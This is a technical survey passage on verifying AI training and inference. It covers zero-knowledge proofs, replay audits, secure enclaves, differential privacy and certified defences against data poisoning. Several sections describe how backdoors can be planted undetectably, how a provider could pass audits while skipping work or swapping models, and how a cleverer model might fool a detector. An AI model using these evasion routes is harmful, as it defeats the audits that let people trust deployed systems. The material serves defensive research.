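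The most detailed results so far are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights, without running any inputs through them, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method resembles bound propagation, but it tracks the distribution of each layer's values instead of limits on them. It starts with averages and covariances and can add further terms for departures from a normal distribution.

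In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method beat random sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. In tests on rare events in networks with four hidden layers, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,700 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples. That many samples would give almost no information about events so rare.

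The theorems behind the method limit its average error over random weights, so they don't guarantee its accuracy on any particular trained network. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used the estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, the training was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the weights were no longer random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved towards simpler cases rather than larger ones. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, its researchers turned to random networks after methods that use a model's internals had beaten naive sampling in earlier experiments. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates, again for random networks.

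*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it to correct an estimate. The researcher thinks good toy examples would be a major advance and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. Until such examples exist, heuristic arguments can't support a decision about a trained model.

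### What counts as a right answer

Compact proofs have worked so far on tasks with an undisputed answer. Gross and colleagues' method can bound the average of any formally defined score, and accuracy is an obvious choice when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Even then, the cubic proof's 95.3% bound leaves about 790,000 lists unproved. The models get only about 13,000 lists wrong on average, but an attacker would look for those.

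ARC's estimates depend in the same way on the detector $C$. One proposal is to build the detector from language models that investigate each output for signs of trouble, but a model cleverer than the detector might learn to fool it. The learned specifications discussed earlier have the same weakness. *A Mike's-Eye View* says ARC still needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes, and describes this as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. A complete explanation of a model's weights would show how the model produces its answers, but someone would still have to decide which answers count as manipulation.

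## Can a developer prove how a model was trained and which model is in use?

A developer can make a precise claim about how it trained a model without defining manipulation, because the claim refers to data, code and weights, and training requires all of these in exact form. It is hard to prove the claim to an outsider who can't afford to repeat the training and isn't allowed to see the data or the weights, which are usually trade secrets. Similarly, someone who sends a prompt to a company's deployed model gets back only text and can't tell which weights produced it.

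*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into proofs that the declared procedure produced the weights (verifiable training), that a specific model got the reported score (verifiable testing), and that a specific model gave a particular answer (verifiable inference).

### Proving a single update

The developer first publishes commitments, which are short cryptographic fingerprints of the training data, the code and the starting weights. A common type of fingerprint is the Merkle root. To compute it, the developer splits the data into pieces, hashes each piece (a hash is a short number that is, in practice, unique to its input), hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left. Changing a single word in the data changes the root. The developer can prove that a collection of a billion documents contains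 a particular one by showing about 30 hashes, without revealing the other documents.

After training, the developer also publishes a fingerprint of the final weights. The statement to prove is that the developer knows data, code and a series of weights $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_T$ that match the published fingerprints and satisfy

$$w_{t+1}=U(w_t,B_t)\quad\text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T-1$$

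Here $U$ is the declared update rule and $B_t$ is the batch of examples that the declared schedule assigns to step $t$. The developer must also fix any random seeds in advance, because otherwise it could train many times and keep whichever result it preferred.

The weights of the two-neuron valve network went from $(1,-1)$ to $(0.8,-1.1)$ in one such step. Given fingerprints of the old weights, the training example and the new weights, a zero-knowledge proof could convince a checker that a step on that example turns the old weights into the new ones, without revealing any of the numbers.

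Checking can take far less work than training because a checker can test a large calculation at a random point. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that $AB=C$ for matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Recomputing the product takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes $3n^2$ multiplications, about 1,400 times fewer when $n$ is 4,096. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

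Many zero-knowledge systems use a related test, the sumcheck protocol, on numbers hidden behind commitments. They work back through the network layer by layer and use lookup tables for functions such as ReLU that aren't simple sums and products. The random choices can come from a hash of the proof so far, which replaces the exchange of messages between prover and checker with a file that anyone can check later.

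To check a whole run, the checker confirms that each update's proof starts with the fingerprint that ended the previous one. A run of a million updates would leave a million proofs to check. The developer can combine them by recursion, proving that a checker would accept two of the proofs, then combining the resulting proofs in the same way until only one is left. This makes the final check quick, but the developer still has to prove every update.

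### Sizes and costs

Published systems have proved complete training runs only for very small models, and single updates for larger ones. zkPoT, from 2023, proves that a declared algorithm produced a logistic regression, a model based on a single weighted sum. Confidential-DPproof also proves that the training added enough random noise to protect individual records. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zkDL flattens the training of an image network into one large circuit and handles tens of millions of parameters. ZKAudit and Kaizen (2024) prove individual updates of image networks. VeriLoRA works on a 13-billion-parameter language model, but only for LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

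Most of the performance figures below come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a system of the same name.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A whole training run | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments |
| Confidential-DPproof | A whole run with privacy noise | 41,000 | 100 hours |
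| ZKAudit | One update | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One update | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One update of the added matrices | 13 billion | about 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens, no updates | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |

For some of these systems, checking a proof takes much less time than producing it. A Kaizen proof is 1.63 MB and takes only 0.13 seconds to check. Confidential-DPproof produces no proof file, so its auditor has to stay online for the full 100 hours.

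### Proving the result instead of the steps

A developer can avoid proving every update by proving something about the final weights instead. An approach from 2025 known as "optimum vicinity" does this for models whose loss has the shape of a single bowl. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ everywhere, the distance from the weights $w$ to the best possible weights $w^*$ satisfies

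$$\lVert w-w^*\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}{\mu}$$

The developer then only needs to prove that the slope at the final weights is small. If $\mu$ is 2 and the slope is 0.02, the weights are within 0.01 of the best ones, no matter how the developer found them. A neural network's loss generally has many valleys, so this bound doesn't apply to it.

zkLLMPoT (October 2026) works for large language models and also skips the updates, even though its full name includes "proof of training". The auditor first chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to the weights $\theta$, and only then does the auditor reveal the test texts $S$, so the developer can't tune the weights to them. The developer then proves that

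$$v=\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(S))$$

where $v$ is the score. The score might be the model's average error in predicting the next token, or the difference in error between two groups of people. For a safety check, it might measure how readily the model refuses certain requests.

This statement contains no training data, starting weights or updates, so a company that had copied the weights from a competitor could also prove it. In Peng and colleagues' terms, zkLLMPoT is a system for verifiable testing. It proves a model claim about the texts the auditor picked. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating a proof as a broader guarantee about a model's safety or provenance.

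Their times are also estimates. They timed the main operations separately, on artificial data with the right dimensions, and added up the results to get 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The test text was 512 tokens long, roughly a page.

### Why repeating a run gives different numbers

An auditor who may see the data and weights could check the training without cryptography by repeating part of it. However, two honest runs often produce slightly different numbers. Computers usually store a network's values in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

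A graphics processor splits a sum of thousands of numbers among many units that work in parallel, and it may combine their results in a different order each run. Other types of chip may split the sum differently. In training, each small difference in the total feeds into the next update, so the final weights differ and their fingerprints won't match.

Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reported a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on eight H100 processors. Forcing a fixed order is harder when a developer splits each layer's matrices across several chips, because the available settings for doing so then reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

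Cryptographic proofs need exact arithmetic, so existing systems first convert the model to whole numbers. But the chips train the model in floating point, so a developer who proved an integer version of the run would probably have a proof about different weights from the ones it trained.

In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) developed an interactive proof in which the prover and the checker both round their numbers. The random test in an exact proof works because a non-zero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point. If the checker also accepts values near zero, the test is weaker, because a non-zero polynomial can easily be close to zero there. A dishonest prover could also shrink a large error a little in every round until it fell within the tolerance. To prevent this, they choose the test points on the unit circle in the complex plane,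 where they can bound both effects. They set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output can't fall within the tolerance before the last check.

The proof has two thresholds, $\Delta_0<\Delta$. The checker accepts every honest proof of a result within $\Delta_0$ of the exact answer, and with high probability it rejects any result more than $\Delta$ away. It may accept or reject results in between.

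This could eventually remove the need for an integer copy, but for now the work is theoretical. It covers circuits made of additions and multiplications, so someone would have to approximate functions such as ReLU. The required precision also grows with the depth of the circuit. If each layer required just one more binary digit of precision, a circuit with 100 layers would need $\Delta_0$ to be $2^{100}$ times smaller than $\Delta$. The 16-bit numbers common in AI have only 8 to 11 significant binary digits. The theorem's requirement may be stricter than necessary, but today's chips fall far short of it.

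### Replaying parts of the run

Auditors can also accept small differences and look for large ones. In proof-of-learning, the developer records intermediate weights and the batches used, and an auditor repeats selected updates to see whether the results are close enough. Models tend to overfit examples they have recently seen, and proof-of-training-data uses this as evidence that the developer trained on those examples. However, some training logs can be forged.

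*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the slopes that determine each update, instead of weights. It is meant for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. Before the work starts, the client briefly runs the declared training on several types of processor and records how much the gradients differ between them. The client uses percentiles of these differences to set the boundary for honest differences, because a single average could hide a large change to a small group of weights.

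The provider then trains the model, saves the weights at regular intervals and posts fingerprints of them. A random draw selects the intervals to audit only after the fingerprints are posted. A committee repeats those intervals from the saved weights and rejects the work if the gradient differences exceed the boundary. The provider pays a deposit beforehand and loses it if the work fails an audit.

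None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tested got past OVIG, not even one designed to stay within the boundary while changing the model's behavior. That attack did get past proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each. Auditing added 14.3% to the computation. Saving the weights every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000.

With fixed training settings, the system wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. But if 0.5% of honest intervals failed and the provider had to pass every check, an audit of 100 intervals would reject an honest provider about 39% of the time.

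Su and colleagues claim to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients, and they leave out attacks on the optimiser's internal state. They assume that most of the committee is honest and that providers care about money, but a lost deposit may not deter someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a valuable model. A replay is also not a certificate in the usual sense, because the committee needs its own processors and access to the data and weights, which a developer may refuse to give.

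### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes a hash of it. The chip can later use a secret key that the manufacturer built in to sign a record containing this hash and a hash of the program's output. An auditor can quickly check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The program runs at close to full speed.

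A valid signature proves only that someone with the secret key signed the record. The claim about training follows only if the manufacturer is honest, its firmware has no serious errors and nobody has broken into the chip. Su and colleagues cite recent evidence that AI programs in such hardware can still be vulnerable to attack through the chip or the machine around it. A few companies make the chips, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a liability for an international agreement because governments would have to trust those companies.

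Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposal to add verification components to AI hardware, using an open design that outsiders could inspect. This would reduce dependence on individual manufacturers. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to design, build and install, and they think an open design would take longer because countries would first have to agree on it.

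### How far is this from a frontier run?

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and training it took about $3.8\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Kaizen, the largest system in the table that proves updates of a whole network, needs 882 seconds per update for 10.1 million parameters. Llama has about 40,000 times as many parameters, so if the proving time grew in proportion, one update would take

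$$882\ \text{seconds}\times 40{,}000 \approx 3.5\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\approx 1.1\ \text{years}$$

The number of updates follows from the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

$$\frac{3.8\times10^{25}}{6\times4.05\times10^{11}}\approx1.6\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens}$$

At 16 million tokens per update, the run takes about a million updates, so proving all of it would take roughly 1.1 million years on one machine. If the developer kept the weights from every step, a million machines could work on different updates and finish in about a year. These estimates are optimistic, because Kaizen's figure is for a small batch of images rather than 16 million tokens.

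Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring a \$100 million run to \$50 trillion. They think a different design could avoid most of the expense. During training, the developer's processors would publish fingerprints of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device belonging to the auditor would record fingerprints of the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent a run. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would repeat each one and prove in zero knowledge that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct under the chips' own rounding rules.

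They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the developer's costs, or \$2 million to \$10 million for a \$100 million run, not counting the proofs. Most of the extra cost comes from forcing a fixed order of operations. Storage would be manageable, at 81 terabytes for the weights from the last 100 steps. They expect a working prototype to take about three years.

So far this is a plan with thirteen open problems. It covers the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but not yet mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, or reinforcement learning. Both are increasingly important for frontier models. The saving also depends on checking a sample, which can miss a change that affects few steps. And no proof about one run can rule out another on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

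### Proving which model gave an answer

Proofs about a model's answers are much closer to practical use. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype it developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. A provider publishes a fingerprint of its model and can then attach a proof to each reply. A client who has the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

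The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. Preparing the fingerprint takes the provider 39 minutes, and the fingerprint then lasts for about 16 million requests.

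Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's technical paper, that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

Proving still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a standard program for running language models. A provider that proved one request in a hundred would therefore use roughly 70 to 95 percent more GPU time to process text. If someone could prove training at the same ratio, proving a \$100 million run would cost another \$7 billion to \$9.5 billion, which is still far less than \$50 trillion.

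Infobae lists several uses that Anthropic has in mind. Independent evaluators could confirm that the public gets the model they tested, companies could detect a compromised server, and regulators could require providers to serve only approved models. An admission rule for deployed models needs this kind of check, because a certificate for one set of weights means little if the provider can secretly run another.

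### The integer copy and the real reply

FlashProve proves that a reply came from an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick that always picks the most probable next token. Commercial chatbots normally use floating-point numbers and pick tokens partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference. None matched the integer model's first choice at every position, though all of them could have come from an honest provider.

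Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original favour different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the disagreements were independent, the two models would produce the same 100-token reply with a probability of $0.932^{100}$, or less than one in a thousand.

By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request. It can also check every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, which allows tokens other than the model's first choice. A floating-point reply from the claimed model is more likely to pass this test, but so is a reply from a similar model. The prototype doesn't check random sampling, and a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short. The prototype also reveals the model's architecture and handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain.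 Anthropic has proved properties of the protocol in Lean, but the fast checker for everyday use has only been tested.

A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself. Solberg's system, Sable, is designed for this and proves every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MB and takes 19 seconds to check.

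The exact arithmetic makes the model somewhat worse. Its first choice of token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, though two other integer models score within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sable's proofs also reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

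*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary floating-point model and allows for rounding. The provider runs its usual software and records intermediate results. It later proves, for a random sample of operations, that each output is close enough to the correct result for the recorded inputs. Since every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from one operation to the next. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix calculations failed the check.

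The guarantee is weak, however, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model for a whole request. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work per proof. Even then, a provider could change one important word in a reply.

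### When the weights change

A fingerprint identifies one exact set of weights, so it changes if a developer fine-tunes the model or compresses it by storing each weight with fewer digits. A checker cannot tell from the old and new fingerprints whether the developer changed one weight slightly or replaced the whole model.

FlashProve's own test shows how easily the link between a training proof and the model in use can break. The integer model came from a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had released with 4-bit weights. Even if Meta had proved the entire training run, that proof would have ended with the fingerprint of Meta's original weights, and FlashProve's proofs would have started from a different fingerprint. Sable has the same gap because the statement it proves does not involve the original model.

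A developer can restore the link by making another run claim, that a declared program turned the old weights into the new ones. The program that converts a model for Sable gives the same result every time, so anyone can repeat the conversion if the original weights are public. If the weights are secret, the developer would need a zero-knowledge proof of the conversion. That should be far easier than proving the training, since compression processes each weight only a few times.

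Proving short fine-tuning runs may also be practical. At VeriLoRA's speed of about 250 seconds per update, proving 1,000 small updates to a 13-billion-parameter model would take about three days on one processor. This estimate applies only to fine-tuning methods that leave the original weights unchanged.

Such a proof establishes where the new weights came from, but the new weights don't automatically keep the properties of the old ones, as the valve network's training step showed. *AViD Workshop 2026* makes the same point about evaluations, whose results may no longer be valid for a modified version. The simplest admission rule would be to require a new certificate for every new fingerprint. Alternatively, a certificate could cover a range of weights, like the range found earlier for the valve network, and the developer would prove that the new weights lie within it.

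A provider can also alter a model's behavior without changing the weights, by adding hidden instructions before the user's text. Song's fingerprint therefore covers the weights, the hidden instructions, and the rule for picking tokens. A provider that edited its hidden instructions would have to publish a new fingerprint, and anyone who had approved the old one would have to decide whether the approval still applied.

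## What does a proof about training say about the model's behaviour?

Suppose a developer writes a constitution, a plain-language document about how its model should behave, and trains the model on it. The developer then proves that the declared code ran on the declared data, including the constitution, and produced the weights now in use. The model might still break the constitution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user may doubt both whether a computer ran the stated program and whether that program reflects what people wanted. A cryptographic certificate can remove only the first doubt.

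In principle, a complete run claim determines every fact about the model, because the data, code, starting weights and random seeds fix the final weights, and those fix how the model responds to any input. But the only general way to work out those facts is to train the model and examine it, which brings back the problem of proving things about large networks. A run claim avoids this problem only if the training procedure guarantees some property regardless of what the model learns.

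### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$P(M(A)\in S)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P(M(B)\in S)+\delta$$

The probabilities come from the random numbers used in training. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting how much each example can contribute to an update and then adding random noise.

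The outcome could be "the trained model gives out Anna's phone number". With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, adding one training example can raise that outcome's probability from one in a million to at most 1.11 in a million, since $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.11. This bound on the model's behavior follows from the training procedure, without anyone looking at the weights.

The factors multiply when several examples change. Changing fifty examples allows a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148. The probability of a one-in-a-million outcome could then rise to 148 in a million. For an outcome that started at 1%, the bound exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. With 139 examples, the same is true even for the one-in-a-million outcome. If $\delta$ isn't zero, it grows too, by a factor of about 1,400 for fifty examples. This guarantee therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can slip a few hundred documents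 into the training data.

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from one person's records, but not what it learns from thousands of raters who all preferred flattering answers. This would be hard to avoid, because a model that no large group of examples could influence would not learn anything.

The guarantee is also a property of the training procedure, since a run without noise could have produced the same weights. An outsider therefore needs a run claim that the developer added the noise, such as the one Confidential-DPproof establishes.

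### Partition and vote

Another way to limit each training example's influence is to split up the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a method that assigns each example to one of many partitions by its hash. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition, and the classifiers vote on every answer. Inserting or deleting one example affects one partition, so it can change at most one vote.

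Suppose 70 out of 100 classifiers vote "stop sign", 20 vote "speed limit" and 10 vote for other signs. Each vote that moves from "stop sign" to "speed limit" narrows the gap by two, so after 24 changes "stop sign" still wins by 46 to 44. In general, the answer stays the same after $r$ changes if the winner leads by at least $2r+1$ votes. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, stress that this holds even if the data are already poisoned. If someone has inserted up to 24 bad examples, the vote still gives the answer it would have given without them, though that answer may be wrong for other reasons.

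On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the method certified at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions in the training set. A variant for attackers who can change only labels certified half of the test images against more than 300 changes, because its classifiers can learn visual features from all the training images. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, raised the share of certified CIFAR-10 images by at most 3.87 percentage points. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers the attacker's chosen answer. This assumes that the pattern has no effect unless the attacker has also poisoned the training data.

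These counts are pessimistic because they assume that one bad example can change a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many wrong labels each classifier can tolerate. On CIFAR-10, this certified an ensemble of ten partitions against up to 26.5% more label changes, at the median, than the older count did for 1,000 partitions. However, the exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width.

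*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends randomised smoothing from single inputs to whole training sets. Rose and Oprea train classifiers on random samples of the data, with noise added to the examples and labels. Their certificates can hold for attacks limited in several ways at once, including how many examples the attacker changes, how far each one moves and how much the attacker alters the test input.

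### Voting on the next token

Ghitu and Wicker apply the voting method to language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each model in the ensemble votes on the next token. A certificate for a later token must allow for changes to the earlier ones, because an attacker who changes the first token changes the context for everything after it.

They also distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 60 models vote for "send", 30 for the harmless synonym "transfer" and 10 for the harmful "delete". An attacker must change 15 votes to bring "transfer" level with "send" but 25 to bring "delete" level, so the harmful word is harder to force.

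In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of tools against an attacker who could modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. In another, on models trained from human preferences, the stability certificates reached eight tokens. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The developer has to run many models for every token, which Ghitu and Wicker consider an open problem. Their certificates cover only data added after the initial training, so voting would not stop a backdoor that all the models inherit from the same base model.

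All these certificates depend on a run claim. If a developer secretly trained every model on the whole dataset, the votes would probably agree more often and the certificates would look stronger, but one poisoned example could affect all the models. A user who sees only the votes cannot tell the difference.

### Bounding all the weights a run could reach

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model and an ordinary training procedure. It applies bound propagation to the training updates to calculate a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could cause it to take.

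For example, take the valve network with its original weights, $a=1$ and $b=-1$, and the training example with input 2 and label 0.5. Suppose an attacker can change the label to anything between 0.4 and 0.6. After one step with $\eta=0.1$, $a$ lies between 0.76 and 0.84, and $b$ between $-1.12$ and $-1.08$. At input 5 the network computes $5a+4b$, which is therefore between $-0.68$ and $-0.12$. The run claim thus implies a model claim, that the trained network gives an undesirable negative valve opening at input 5 whatever label the attacker chose.

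The ranges quickly become too wide. If the developer trains on the same example again, the weights don't change, because the first step has already fitted the label exactly. But the interval calculation leaves out the connection between the label and the weights, so it widens the range for $a$ to 0.68 to 0.92, three times its true width. This can happen at every step of a long run.

For a classifier with 10 parameters, 128 training examples and one wrong label, the interval method took about two seconds. An exact method took 54 minutes and reduced the total width of the ranges from 340 to 15. Sosnin and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layer of a small network for retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed a condition absent from its earlier training data. The certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 of those 3,000 images could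 have wrong labels.

On handwritten digits, voting gave stronger guarantees in every comparison, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. Larger networks and longer training weaken the interval bounds. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless within a few updates, especially when there are many classes.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the entire training run and the tests into one optimisation problem, which gives the exact effect of the worst possible attack. They tried this on models with a single linear layer. With 100 training examples, the solver could prove its answer exact within an hour only for attacks on fewer than six labels. The result holds for one random seed and one order of the data, so a developer who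 wants others to rely on it must also prove that the real run used that seed and order.

### Removing and excluding data

People sometimes have a legal right to make a company delete their data, but a trained model may still contain traces of it. Exact unlearning requires the developer to produce the same model that training without the deleted records would have produced. If the developer trained separate models on partitions of the data, it only has to retrain the ones trained on those records. Approximate unlearning allows a small statistical difference from a retrained model, with a bound similar to the one in differential privacy. Some methods estimate the effect of a deletion from the gradients of the loss, but Sosnin and colleagues warn that certificates from these methods can be inaccurate when the loss has more than one local minimum, as it does for neural networks. They suggest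 using abstract gradient training to certify that an answer would stay the same after up to $n$ deletions. A company could then keep giving that answer while it retrained the model.

A developer can also prove that it did not train a model on particular content, such as copyrighted works. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) note in *ZKBoost* that the developer can do this by combining a proof of training with a second proof that the same dataset excludes that content.

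If a developer proves that some information was absent from the training data, how much this implies about the model's behaviour depends on whether the model could get the information another way. Suppose a password consists of 20 random digits, and the developer proves that neither the password nor anything derived from it appears in the training data. The model then has a one in $10^{20}$ chance of guessing it in one attempt. Leaving out a laboratory protocol gives much less protection, because a capable model might reconstruct the protocol from textbooks or find it online after deployment.

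### Fair procedures and correct code

Some training procedures build a behavioral aim into every step. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) does this for decision trees, which classify people through a series of questions such as "is the income above 30,000?". Its training algorithm limits how much the answer to each question can reveal about a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that every question in the tree stays within the limit. On four datasets, including ones about criminal reoffending and credit defaults, an auditor could check this in under two minutes.

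The proof shows that the developer followed the procedure, but not that the finished tree will treat next year's applicants fairly. The evidence that limiting each question makes the tree fairer came from experiments, and those applicants may differ from the people in the training data.

Developers can also prove that their training code is correct, as Selsam, Liang and Dill did in 2017 with Certigrad, a system written in the proof assistant Lean. Training programs often estimate the slopes of the loss from random samples, and a wrong formula may go unnoticed because the model still improves somewhat. Selsam and colleagues proved that Certigrad's estimates equal the true slopes on average, and used the system to train a small image model about as well as with the standard software TensorFlow. The proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. It also holds whatever the loss rewards.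 The step that made the valve network's output negative used the right slopes, so verified code would have produced the same weights.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Run claims may be most useful against a dishonest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Someone with a secret key can slightly change almost any input to get the answer they want. Without the key, a tester who can only send inputs to the model can't distinguish it from one without a backdoor. For certain kinds of networks that rely heavily on random numbers, even an inspector with the weights and the training data can't tell.

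The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the stronger result doesn't cover how developers train today's language models. A proof about every input would still rule out a backdoor, but nobody can produce such a proof for most models. Where inspection fails, evidence about how the model was made could be more useful than access to its weights. For example, if the developer changed the model after training, its weights would not match the output of the declared run.

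An ordinary proof of training isn't always enough, though. In the stronger result, the dishonest developer runs the declared algorithm faithfully on the declared data and cheats only in choosing the "random" numbers. Making the developer commit to a seed in advance doesn't help if the seed is doctored. Instead, the developer could commit to one number, the auditor could then announce another, and the program could derive all its random choices from the two combined. The combination is unpredictable as long as one of them chose honestly. The auditor would also have to check the data, because a developer can plant a cruder backdoor by adding poisoned examples and then training faithfully on them.

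### Searching for a trigger

*VPN*, by Sun, Usman and colleagues, instead examines only the finished network. It defines a trigger as a small square of fixed pixel values at a fixed position that makes the network give the same wrong answer for nearly every image in a test set. The algorithm uses a solver to check, one image at a time, whether any pixel values in any such square would produce that answer. A trigger may fail on at most $k$ images, so it must work on at least one of any $k+1$. If the solver rules out every such square for each of $k+1$ images, no trigger exists for the test set.

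Their digit images measure 24 by 24 pixels, so a 3-by-3 square has 484 possible positions. With ten possible answers, the solver must answer up to 4,840 questions per image. On two small networks that Sun and colleagues had deliberately poisoned, the algorithm found triggers that made the networks classify between 94.7% and 96.7% of digits as "7". For a traffic-sign network with about 140,000 parameters, the search took 85 minutes.

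The search also found triggers in networks trained on clean data. One worked on 57% of images in one network and 68% in another. The experiments therefore didn't prove that any network was free of triggers. The published algorithm also treats a solver timeout as if no trigger existed, so a report that a network is clean counts as a proof only if the solver finished every question.

This weakens the case for relying on evidence about the training run. A perfect record would have shown that those networks were trained honestly on clean data and that nobody had planted the triggers, but an attacker could still have used them.

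### Why learned goals don't follow

The guarantees that hold for larger models concern how much the model depends on particular data. They can limit the influence of a few examples, or show that the model was not trained on a certain file. But a model's goal usually comes from what many examples have in common, and those examples may be consistent with more than one goal.

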